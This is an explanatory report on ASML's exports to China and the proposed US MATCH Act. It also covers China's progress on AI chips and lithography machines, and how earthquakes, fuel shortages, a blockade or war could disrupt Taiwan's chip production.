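| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | about €9.5 billion | 29% |
| 2026 (expected) | about €9 billion | about 20% |

The 2026 amount is the expected 20% share of the €44–45 billion in total sales that ASML forecast in October. China provided a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, which exclude servicing and upgrades, but news reports often give this as its share of all sales.

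Part of the growth came from a backlog of orders. ASML had more orders than it could fill in 2021 and 2022, and Chinese customers received less than half of what they had ordered. When chipmakers elsewhere delayed deliveries in 2023, ASML used the free capacity to catch up on the Chinese orders. Chinese fabs were also buying ahead of expected restrictions and building capacity for older types of chip that the rules didn't cover. The fall in China's share in 2026 is mostly due to the AI boom raising sales elsewhere, since sales to China seem to have changed little.

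In 2025, China accounted for about a third of ASML's €24.5 billion in machine sales, or about €8.1 billion. The rest of ASML's revenue from China, roughly €1.4 billion by this estimate, came from servicing and upgrades. A ban on servicing alone would therefore cost ASML much less than a ban on machines, although it might hurt Chinese fabs sooner.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at risk from the act at up to $9 billion, nearly all of its sales in China. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated €5–7 billion, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), but thought ASML could sell most of the affected machines to other customers.

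For at least the next two years, ASML could probably sell the immersion machines that Chinese fabs can't buy to memory makers or foundries elsewhere, because it can't keep up with demand. Dry machines for older chips would be harder to sell elsewhere, because Chinese companies are building so many of the world's new fabs for those chips. The shortage will also end at some point, and customers that ASML loses to a Chinese toolmaker may not come back.

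### What the MATCH Act would require

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on April 13, with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer among the co-sponsors. A week later Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, offered a rewritten version for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The two texts work in much the same way.

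American officials would begin with a review listing chokepoint equipment and the Chinese fabs of greatest concern. A machine counts as a chokepoint if no "country of concern" (a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) makes a comparable one in sufficient numbers. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese machine would be comparable if advanced chipmakers outside those countries would be as willing to use it as the market leader's. Production would be sufficient if it could meet 75% of current demand from the countries of concern.

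The bill then requires a ban on chokepoint equipment for all Chinese-owned fabs, whatever they make. For the listed fabs, the ban would cover all chipmaking equipment within reach of American law, including ordinary machines such as dry DUV scanners. The list includes fabs that make advanced chips, fabs owned by SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the factories of Chinese toolmakers. Foreign companies' existing fabs in China, such as TSMC's in Nanjing, would be exempt.

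American diplomats would start talks at once to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt the same restrictions under their own laws. If a country missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's exports. It could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the finished machines or by forbidding the use of American components in machines for China.

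The legal basis is very broad. Both texts set the de minimis threshold at zero. They also cover any foreign machine containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which includes practically every modern machine. ASML would still need American permission even if it replaced the San Diego lasers in its DUV scanners with Japanese ones.

| Provision | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 |
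|---|---|---|
| Review of equipment and fabs | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time waiver | Up to 90 more days | Up to 60 more days |
| Immersion DUV machines | All named in the text | Covered through American control numbers |
| Huawei and the foundry Hua Hong | Named | Not named; covered if they meet the general definition |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed |
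| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the Senate deadline would fall on May 30, 2027 and the House deadline on August 28. A waiver would move the Senate deadline to August 28 and the House deadline to October 27. Officials could use the waiver only if an ally was already taking verifiable steps towards equivalent controls, and they would have to explain how they were preventing China from stockpiling machines in the meantime.

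The Senate bill puts all immersion machines on the list from the start, without waiting for the review, along with three kinds of deposition and etching tools. The House substitute doesn't contain the word "immersion", but it automatically includes everything under the American control number 3B001. That number already covers immersion machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm, including the NXT:1970i, the NXT:1980i and all later models. In practice, both texts would end ASML's immersion sales to Chinese-owned fabs.

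Both texts define servicing to include remote help, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice, which would stop companies from supporting a fab without sending engineers there. The House substitute's servicing clause requires only a licence, but another clause requires officials to certify every year that they judge servicing applications by the same standard as sales, which is a presumption of denial.

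Under the MATCH Act, an ally could regain control of its exports by adopting rules equivalent to America's. Once the Netherlands did so, American officials could lift the American rules for Dutch exports. If they later found that the Dutch had weakened their rules or become generous with licences, they would have 60 days to reimpose the American ones. The Act would write the bargain of 2023 and 2024 into law, but with a deadline and no option for the Dutch to decline.

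### The bill in December 2026

Congress rarely passes export control bills on their own, so supporters of the MATCH Act tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By July it was one of three China measures that lawmakers wanted to include. Beijing protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On July 22 the House passed an early version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The narrow margin is little indication of support for the MATCH Act, since most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran.

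On the morning of December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed until 2027. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the final defence bill, which included a version of the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. As of December 9, the House had not voted, and the bill would still need the Senate's approval and President Trump's signature.

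The December version is softer than the original, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, so the April deadlines and lists may have changed. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies may now sell to China. He did not name the tools, but the Dutch government clearly expected them to include ASML's immersion machines. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on December 9 to lobby against the bill. He had already raised it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on an earlier visit, which Dutch IT Channel covered in *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*.

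The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) suggests the Dutch campaign may have come too late. The timing was bad because Congress was angry about Nvidia chips reaching China through a Singapore company, and the Justice Department unsealed an indictment in that case on the same day the defence bill came out.

### The arguments over a ban

The bill's sponsors argue that China is buying from American allies what it cannot build itself. American Compass, a conservative think tank, and two allied groups also wrote to House leaders that China was exploiting gaps in the controls. In October 2025 the House's committee on China reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign toolmakers in the previous year. It found that Dutch and Japanese companies could sell to some Chinese fabs that were off limits to American companies.

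The sales figures support them, and so does the machine's range of uses. An NXT:1980i can print 28 nm chips for cars in single exposures, or the finest layers of a 7 nm AI chip through multiple patterning. When the Dutch government licenses one for a fab that makes older chips, it relies on the fab's account of its plans and on the machine staying there. Under a countrywide ban, it wouldn't have to rely on either. This is a good argument for banning immersion machines, but a much weaker one for banning every dry scanner at the listed fabs.

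American toolmakers also have a commercial interest in the bill. Both texts refer to a "level global playing field", and the House substitute forbids waivers that would put American companies at a disadvantage. This interest doesn't invalidate the security argument, but it helps explain why Dutch politicians suspect that ASML would lose business because of restrictions that Washington had already placed on its own companies.

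The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. In November it told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It also formally rejected the bill over sovereignty and the economic risks (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", because rules and agreements already existed. Other European countries support the Dutch position, according to ABC News.

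The Netherlands has a fair complaint. It stopped the EUV sale in 2019, at some cost to its largest company, and tightened its rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the US imposes its law even on an ally that cooperates, other governments have less reason to cooperate. But Jetten's claim that the bill is unnecessary depends on the existing rules being strict enough, and the Netherlands doesn't publish the licensing figures that outsiders could use to check this.

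Finance Minister Eelco Heinen has argued that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage, The Hague Insider reports. ASML similarly points out that its NXT:1980i design dates from 2015 and is several generations behind its newest machines. But that gap matters less than the one between the NXT:1980i and the Chinese machines a Chinese fab could buy instead. So far, no Chinese immersion machine comes close to it in volume production.

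ASML also argues that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmakers. Its former chief executive Peter Wennink warned in 2023 that more pressure would make China double its efforts. Sponsors of a ban can reply that China has funded the development of its own lithography machines for many years and has had strong reason to hurry since 2019. More money would probably not speed up that work much.

But toolmakers also need customers who will run an unreliable machine in a working fab and help find its faults, as TSMC did for ASML. While Chinese fabs can still get ASML's NXT:1980i, they have little commercial reason to use a worse Chinese machine. A full ban would leave them without the ASML option, so ASML is probably right that a ban would help its Chinese competitors. How many years it would save them depends on how close they already are to matching ASML, and they are much closer in dry machines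 than in immersion.

If Congress passes a version close to the April texts, the Dutch government will have to either adopt the American restrictions as Dutch law or let American officials decide on ASML's exports to China. Adopting them would keep the Dutch licensing office in charge, but the government would have to defend the decision to its own parliament. Either way, Chinese fabs would lose access to new immersion machines unless ASML broke American law while relying on San Diego for the light source in every EUV machine it sells.

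## How far has China got in making AI chips without them?

Chinese companies can now design AI chips and make them in China without TSMC. As of December 2026, they use a process roughly equal to one TSMC introduced in 2020, and Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, produces less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Chinese chipmakers still depend on ASML, because the lithography machines in their advanced fabs are almost all Dutch.

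### SMIC's best process

SMIC's newest process, N+3, reached the market in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. N+3 is a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm process and falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). Some press reports nonetheless call it a 5 nm process.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, used an electron microscope to compare slices of the Kirin with slices of a phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV for a few layers. SMIC had matched N6's density without EUV. To form the thin silicon ridges that carry a transistor's current, SMIC seems to print lines 128 nm apart and double the number of lines twice, which leaves the ridges 32 nm apart.

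Its finest wires are even closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop processors, but SMIC has not overtaken Intel. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that achieving this density made SMIC's process more complicated and harder to control, and its chips less efficient. Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer arithmetic on one watt than Huawei's fastest core did on 4.5 watts, though some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design. The physical measurements come from only a handful of cuts, so the comparison between the two processes is more reliable than any single number.

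A phone processor is easier to make than an AI chip because it is smaller. The Kirin 9030 measures about 1.4 cm², and the die in Huawei's Ascend 910 series about 6.7 cm². With 0.3 defects per cm², the simple yield formula gives 66% for the phone die and 13% for the AI die. So SMIC could sell N+3 phone chips for years before it could make large AI dies on the process at a reasonable cost. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected significant yield problems, mainly because of the closely spaced wires.

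SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The best-known estimate for AI chips made on its older 7 nm process is about 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Financial Times in February 2025. By the same formula, a 40% yield corresponds to about 0.14 defects per cm². The real defect density may be higher, since Huawei can switch off faulty parts of a die and still sell it.

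### How many AI chips Huawei can make

SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative. It also expected Huawei to add its own fabs, which The Decoder reported could match SMIC's capacity in 2026. These expectations for Huawei seem to have been too optimistic. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

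Estimates of Huawei's output are much lower than this capacity would allow. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, double the 2025 number. Neither figure is a count of finished chips, and Kessler gave his while arguing that the controls worked.

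The Bloomberg plan would need 1.2 million working dies, since each 910C contains two. With about 80 dies on a wafer and a 40% yield, SMIC would get 32 working dies per wafer and need 37,500 wafers for the year. That is about 3,100 a month, or 5% of the capacity SemiAnalysis forecast. Either SMIC's capacity or yield is much lower than these estimates, or something other than logic wafers limits Huawei.

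Epoch AI thinks the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's AI chip production. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026, based on the number of chips produced and the performance of each. This estimate allows for stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, as well as slower substitutes. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028.

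However, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats SMIC's capacity as a pressing limit. Both views could be right if SMIC serves Huawei first, because Huawei would then run short of memory while smaller designers waited for wafers. The loss of TSMC's 16 nm and 7 nm processes in November has probably lengthened that queue.

### Chinese memory and the gap with Nvidia

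HBM is hard to make because a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. If a memory maker adds each of eight dies successfully 95% of the time, only 66% of the stacks work (0.95⁸). The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies bought heavily beforehand. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million stacks.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's best hope of replacing foreign HBM. In 2025 analysts expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators. It has been working on HBM3, which SK Hynix began selling in 2022, while Nvidia now uses HBM4. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT announced mass production on a new generation of its memory process in September 2026. The first products were phone memory, but HBM uses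 similar cells, so the better process should eventually improve CXMT's HBM too.

Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. According to the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025, its Ascend 950 chips would perform two quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and the version with faster memory would read four terabytes a second. Nvidia lists Rubin at 35 quadrillion operations a second for training, with a memory speed of about 22 terabytes a second. The next Ascend, the 960, was supposed to double the 950's computing speed and more than double its memory speed. Ma reports that Huawei has brought one version of the 960 forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. That version would still have about a ninth of Rubin's computing speed.

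Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and outperformed Nvidia's 72-GPU rack of 2025, but used roughly four times as much electricity. China can build power stations quickly, so this is less of a problem there than it would be in the United States. However, the approach doesn't ease China's shortage of chips, because each system needs more of them.

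### Chinese immersion machines

China's main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002 but has not yet succeeded commercially with machines for the most demanding layers. It built a prototype dry 193 nm machine in 2011 but has sold almost none since, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chinese fabs bought machines from ASML instead.

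The more promising effort began around Huawei. Citing a Financial Times investigation, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that Huawei is investing in suppliers and persuading fabs to try their products. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, helped develop an immersion machine that SMIC and Huawei are now testing. The machine's projection lenses come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Yuliangsheng may have got them from older ASML machines. If so, it can't build many more machines until a Chinese company learns to make the lenses.

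In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, began producing immersion machines with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. ASML plans to make about 170 in 2027. A source told Reuters that the Chinese machine needs more testing and is still far from matching ASML's.

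The number of machines Aishengna builds is a poor guide to how many chips they could make, because the company hasn't published how many wafers they expose an hour or how much of the time they run. Suppose a 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion exposures. A machine that exposes 300 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 173,000 exposures in a 30-day month, enough for roughly 3,500 finished wafers. Twenty of them could process about 70,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. At 100 wafers an hour and 40% running time, twenty machines could process fewer than 12,000, even if their overlay were good enough for multiple patterning.

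### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that engineers in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

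The team had taken parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and rebuilding lithography components, with a camera filming each desk. The government wanted the prototype to produce its first working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later.

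Nobody had publicly reported such a chip by early December 2026. In October Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented a prototype EUV light source that month. It produced 15 watts, and the company said 90% of its components were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao Silex promised a commercial version in three to five years.

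Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalled that China had announced a 193 nm machine a few years earlier, but had not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Ahn suspected that the new announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Chinese research teams also have to show results to keep their state funding.

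### From light to a production machine

Langdao Silex's light source is far too weak for a fab. ASML's first volume EUV machine exposed about 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source. If speed falls in proportion to power, a 15-watt source would allow seven or eight an hour. A 5 nm-class wafer needs around 14 EUV exposures, so a machine that ran half the time would finish fewer than 200 wafers a month, while TSMC's 5 nm fabs process tens of thousands.

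The optics matter as much as the light source. If each Chinese mirror reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, less than 1% would remain after 11 reflections instead of about 2%, so the light source would need more than twice the power. More power would not correct errors in the mirrors' shape. Reuters' sources named optics as the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines.

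The uptime of an EUV machine takes years to improve. Tin gradually dirties the collector mirror, the laser misses droplets, and parts fail in ways that engineers discover only after exposing many thousands of wafers. Every stop holds up the rest of the fab. ASML and its customers needed 13 years to get from the first research machines to volume production.

China knows which approach worked, so it can skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as trying xenon before tin. Better AI could also shorten the work on software and simulation. But Chinese toolmakers lack suppliers with the experience of Zeiss and Trumpf, and Chinese fabs depend on foreign photoresist. The AI Futures Project notes that domestic producers have less than 1% of the Chinese market even for DUV resists.

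### Forecasts for Chinese lithography

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its forecast on how long ASML and its customers took. In one method, the group matches China's current machines to past ASML models, treating Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to introduce a machine good enough for 7 nm chips, and TSMC began volume production of those chips three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach these points in 2033 and 2036. For EUV, the group matches the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's research machines of 2006–2008, which gives an estimate of 2037–2039.

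The other method counts from the start of each industry's work and gives 2032–2038 for immersion DUV and 2038–2044 for EUV. Both methods depend on the history of one company, ASML, which spent some years waiting for customers to need a better machine. China's customers already need one, so in that respect the dates are probably too late, although the group presents them only as a starting point for a full forecast.

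| Who | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 (TrendForce) | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm production around the mid-2030s | Large-scale 5 nm production in the late 2030s |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Entirely Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
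| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 (Reuters) | No forecast | First working chips around 2030 |

The UBS forecast comes from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). These forecasts are more compatible than their dates make them look. China could have a pre-commercial EUV machine in 2030 and still need most of another decade to use such machines profitably. The forecasts for immersion machines differ more, but UBS's could come true with machines that print 28 nm chips well but 7 nm chips badly.

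### Have controls slowed China more than they have spurred it?

Supporters of export controls argue that the restrictions have slowed China's chipmaking. Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020, but five years later its best phone processor used a less dense process from SMIC. Huawei's small share of AI compute also supports their view. Three of Reuters' sources, who had little reason to praise American policy, said that restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

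Huawei's setback came directly from losing TSMC. Equipment controls contributed by keeping SMIC from taking TSMC's place, but SMIC was already behind. SMIC began 14 nm production in 2019, about four years after TSMC's comparable process, and was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022, also about four years behind. SMIC's N+3 process came five years after TSMC's N6. TSMC started making 5 nm chips in 2020, and SMIC still had no true equivalent in late 2026. The lag grew when the next step required EUV, as one would expect if the ban mattered. But each new node is also harder than the last, and SMIC might have slipped further behind anyway.

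Critics of the controls point to the growth of Chinese toolmakers. According to TrendForce, American suppliers provided about half the equipment in memory maker YMTC's fabs before restrictions hit the company in 2022, and it is now moving to fabs with mostly Chinese equipment. Goldman Sachs expects spending on chipmaking equipment in China to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's state chip fund, has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its targets.

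Spending is weak evidence that controls spurred China, because the state had backed SMEE since 2002 and set up the Big Fund in 2014, years before the main restrictions. The timing of Huawei's move into chipmaking equipment is stronger evidence. Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in September 2020, and SiCarrier, from which Yuliangsheng was later spun out, appeared in 2021. Controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers they had lacked. SMIC's sales benefit too. Customers in China provided 90.8% of its record $3.19 billion in third-quarter revenue, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, in the Global Times. But much of that revenue comes from older chips, and the AI boom would have raised it even without controls.

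Both sides may well be right about what they measure. Controls have probably left China with fewer AI chips today but able to build more chipmaking machines later. Whether they slow China down overall depends on the time frame. The lost computing power matters more to someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive than to someone worried about who makes chips in 2040.

### Why stockpiles confuse the evidence

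Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without export controls. Without them, Huawei might still be ordering chips from TSMC, now at 3 nm, SMIC might have had EUV machines since 2019, and SMEE might have even fewer customers. But Beijing might have pursued independence just as hard, since it had announced that goal before the controls began. No other country makes a good comparison, because none combines China's market, state funding and technical base.

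Stockpiling also makes China's progress harder to judge. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, many of them before tighter rules took effect. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC developed its N+3 process with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to stockpiled ASML machines. SMIC's progress is therefore stronger evidence that the export controls came late and left gaps than that China can make advanced chips without ASML.

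Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can limit Huawei's accelerator production within a year or two, because each accelerator it makes uses up some of the stockpile. A ban on new lithography scanners takes much longer to have an effect, since stockpiled scanners keep working as long as someone maintains them.

### Results that would favour each side

Huawei's compute is the easiest result to follow. If it stays below about 5% of Nvidia's through 2028 as the foreign HBM runs out, that will be much stronger evidence that controls slowed China. If CXMT supplies enough HBM for Huawei to pass 10%, controls will have delayed China less than their supporters hoped. A change in American licensing could make this test less reliable, since Chinese companies that can buy good Nvidia chips need fewer from Huawei.

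The AI Futures Project recommends judging China's progress in lithography by the machines chipmakers install, and ignoring announcements. If SMIC were using dozens of Chinese immersion machines on the finest layers of 7 nm chips by 2030, at yields close to those it gets with ASML's, that would support the critics and be several years ahead of the group's base forecast. A working chip from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028 would also be early. If the Chinese machines are still printing only coarse layers in 2030, and SMIC's advanced output still depends on scanners it bought before 2024, the controls will have held China back for a decade at the step that matters most for AI chips.

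## What would happen to AI computing if Taiwan's output stopped?

Chinese fabs make far too few AI chips to replace Taiwan's output, and factories elsewhere would need years to replace it. A stoppage would therefore leave AI companies with little more than the chips they already had, and the harm would depend mostly on how long the stoppage lasted. TSMC has lost a few days of production to recent earthquakes, but it could lose months to a blockade or years to a war.

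### Earthquakes

On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan, the strongest there in 25 years. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The fabs did not lose power, and their EUV machines were not damaged. TSMC scrapped some unfinished wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

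A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on January 21, 2025 cost TSMC an estimated NT$5.3 billion after insurance, according to its *January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake* (2025). The stronger 2024 earthquake had cost it about NT$3 billion, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. The 2025 earthquake probably did more damage because it was closer to Tainan, where TSMC makes many of its most advanced chips. Even so, the loss was less than 2% of that month's revenue, and TSMC didn't change its outlook for the year.

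The earthquakes of 1999 and 2024 are limited evidence of what a worse one would do. In 2024 the shaking at TSMC's fabs reached 5 on Taiwan's intensity scale, which goes up to 7. In 1999 a stronger earthquake in central Taiwan cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu for days. An earthquake directly beneath Hsinchu or Tainan might damage buildings and machines badly enough to close fabs there for months, though TSMC's fabs in other cities would probably keep running.

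### Fuel and helium

Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy and generates roughly half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). LNG is hard to store because it has to stay extremely cold. Taiwan keeps an 11-day reserve, which is due to rise to 14 days in 2027. South Korea can store at least 52 days' worth, and Japan holds about three weeks' worth, according to Taipei Times (2026).

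Taiwan has about a 40-day supply of coal, which provides 35% of its electricity, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*. TSMC uses 9% of the island's electricity, and CSIS expects its share to reach 15% around 2030. So the chip industry's growth is adding to the demand for imported fuel.

The war in Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, tested this system. Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's LNG in 2025. Simorre (2026) explains in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* that Qatar's tankers have to pass through the strait, where the war disrupted shipping, and that strikes damaged Qatar's main gas complex. Taiwan received no Qatari cargoes in April or May, according to S&P Global (2026).

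Taiwan managed without them. American deliveries from March to May rose to 1.33 million tonnes, about triple the amount a year earlier, and Taiwan also received cargoes originally meant for Japan and South Korea. Bloomberg reported in May that there had been no electricity shortages. But replacing the gas was expensive, and in August the state power company Taipower expected its fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion (about $3.8 billion) in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026).

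In October, the world's largest LNG buyer expected the disruption to Qatar's supply to last several more months, according to The National's *World’s top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter* (2026). In July, the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger had warned that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the warning, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Taiwan could cope with losing its largest supplier, as the ministry said, but only because ships from other suppliers could still reach its ports.

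Qatar also provided about 86% of Taiwan's imported helium in 2025. Fabs use helium for cooling and finding leaks, and have no good large-scale substitute. TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen no significant impact. It had expanded its recycling after an earlier shortage, and can recover up to 80–90% of the helium it uses. At 85% recovery, a fab needs to replace only 15%, so a stock that would last one month without recycling lasts more than six. Smaller chipmakers without recycling equipment had longer waits and much higher costs.

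Nuclear power would reduce the need for gas, but not soon. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. On November 28, 2026, voters chose to end the policy of phasing out nuclear energy, but the vote doesn't oblige the government to restart any plant (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026). One plant could restart in about two years. CSIS estimates that the two plants that might reopen would meet at most a tenth of demand in 2030.

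### A quarantine or a blockade

China could cut off Taiwan's fuel without landing troops. In a quarantine, its coast guard would stop and inspect ships, and Beijing would call this law enforcement in its own territory. A blockade, by contrast, is an act of war under international law. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, discussed this difference in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) and noted that Beijing could justify a quarantine by claiming breaches of Chinese law, including on making or exporting chips. China might then let fuel in while trying to control who receives TSMC's chips.

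Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen (2025) say in *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* that gradual pressure on Taiwan's energy supplies is more likely than a sudden blockade or invasion. According to Fox News, they estimate that such pressure could halve Taiwan's electricity generation within weeks and force it to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers.

The most detailed public study of a blockade of Taiwan is *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), which reports on 26 CSIS war games set in 2028. China could use anything from coast guard boardings to missile strikes on Taiwan, American forces and possibly Japan. Taiwan could limit its forces to its own waters or act more aggressively, with or without American help. The organisers fixed how far each side could go in 21 games and let the players decide in the other five.

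Each turn covered a week. The organisers first worked out which merchant ships would sail for Taiwan, then how many would get through, and finally how the cargoes would affect Taiwan's electricity and economy. Gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal ran out after seven weeks and oil after 20.

CSIS also calculated that if no ships got through, Taiwan's electricity production would fall to 20% of its normal level by the ninth week, which it considered enough only for emergency services. TSMC normally uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity, which would be almost half of what remained, before counting its suppliers' needs. The government could hardly give it that much while hospitals and water pumps were short of power.

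Most of the games had less extreme results because some ships got through. Taiwan's own forces could defeat a blockade that relied on boarding. But when China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost, even though Taiwan's military made a maximum effort.

In one game with American escorts, electricity production fell to 35% of normal but recovered fully within 20 weeks. Taiwan and the United States lost more than 100 merchant ships. In all five games without fixed limits, the two sides' naval forces fired on each other, according to Defense News (2025), and two of those games ended in a general war.

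The energy results are more reliable than the military ones because they follow fairly directly from known stocks and consumption. The number of ships that got through depends on assumptions about weapons and tactics that nobody has tested in a modern war. CSIS also assumed a blockade and didn't estimate how likely one was.

A fab would probably stop production well before a general blackout, because it needs steady power around the clock and an interruption can ruin the wafers inside its machines. It also needs regular deliveries of chemicals and parts from Japan, the United States and Europe. Packaged AI chips are light and valuable enough to leave Taiwan by air if planes could still fly, so exporting them might be less of a problem than making them.

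### War damage

After a blockade, TSMC could restart its fabs once power and supplies returned, although it would lose many unfinished wafers and need time to recalibrate its machines. A war might destroy the machines or kill and scatter the engineers who run them. Even an undamaged fab might stay closed if foreign suppliers refused to support it under Chinese control.

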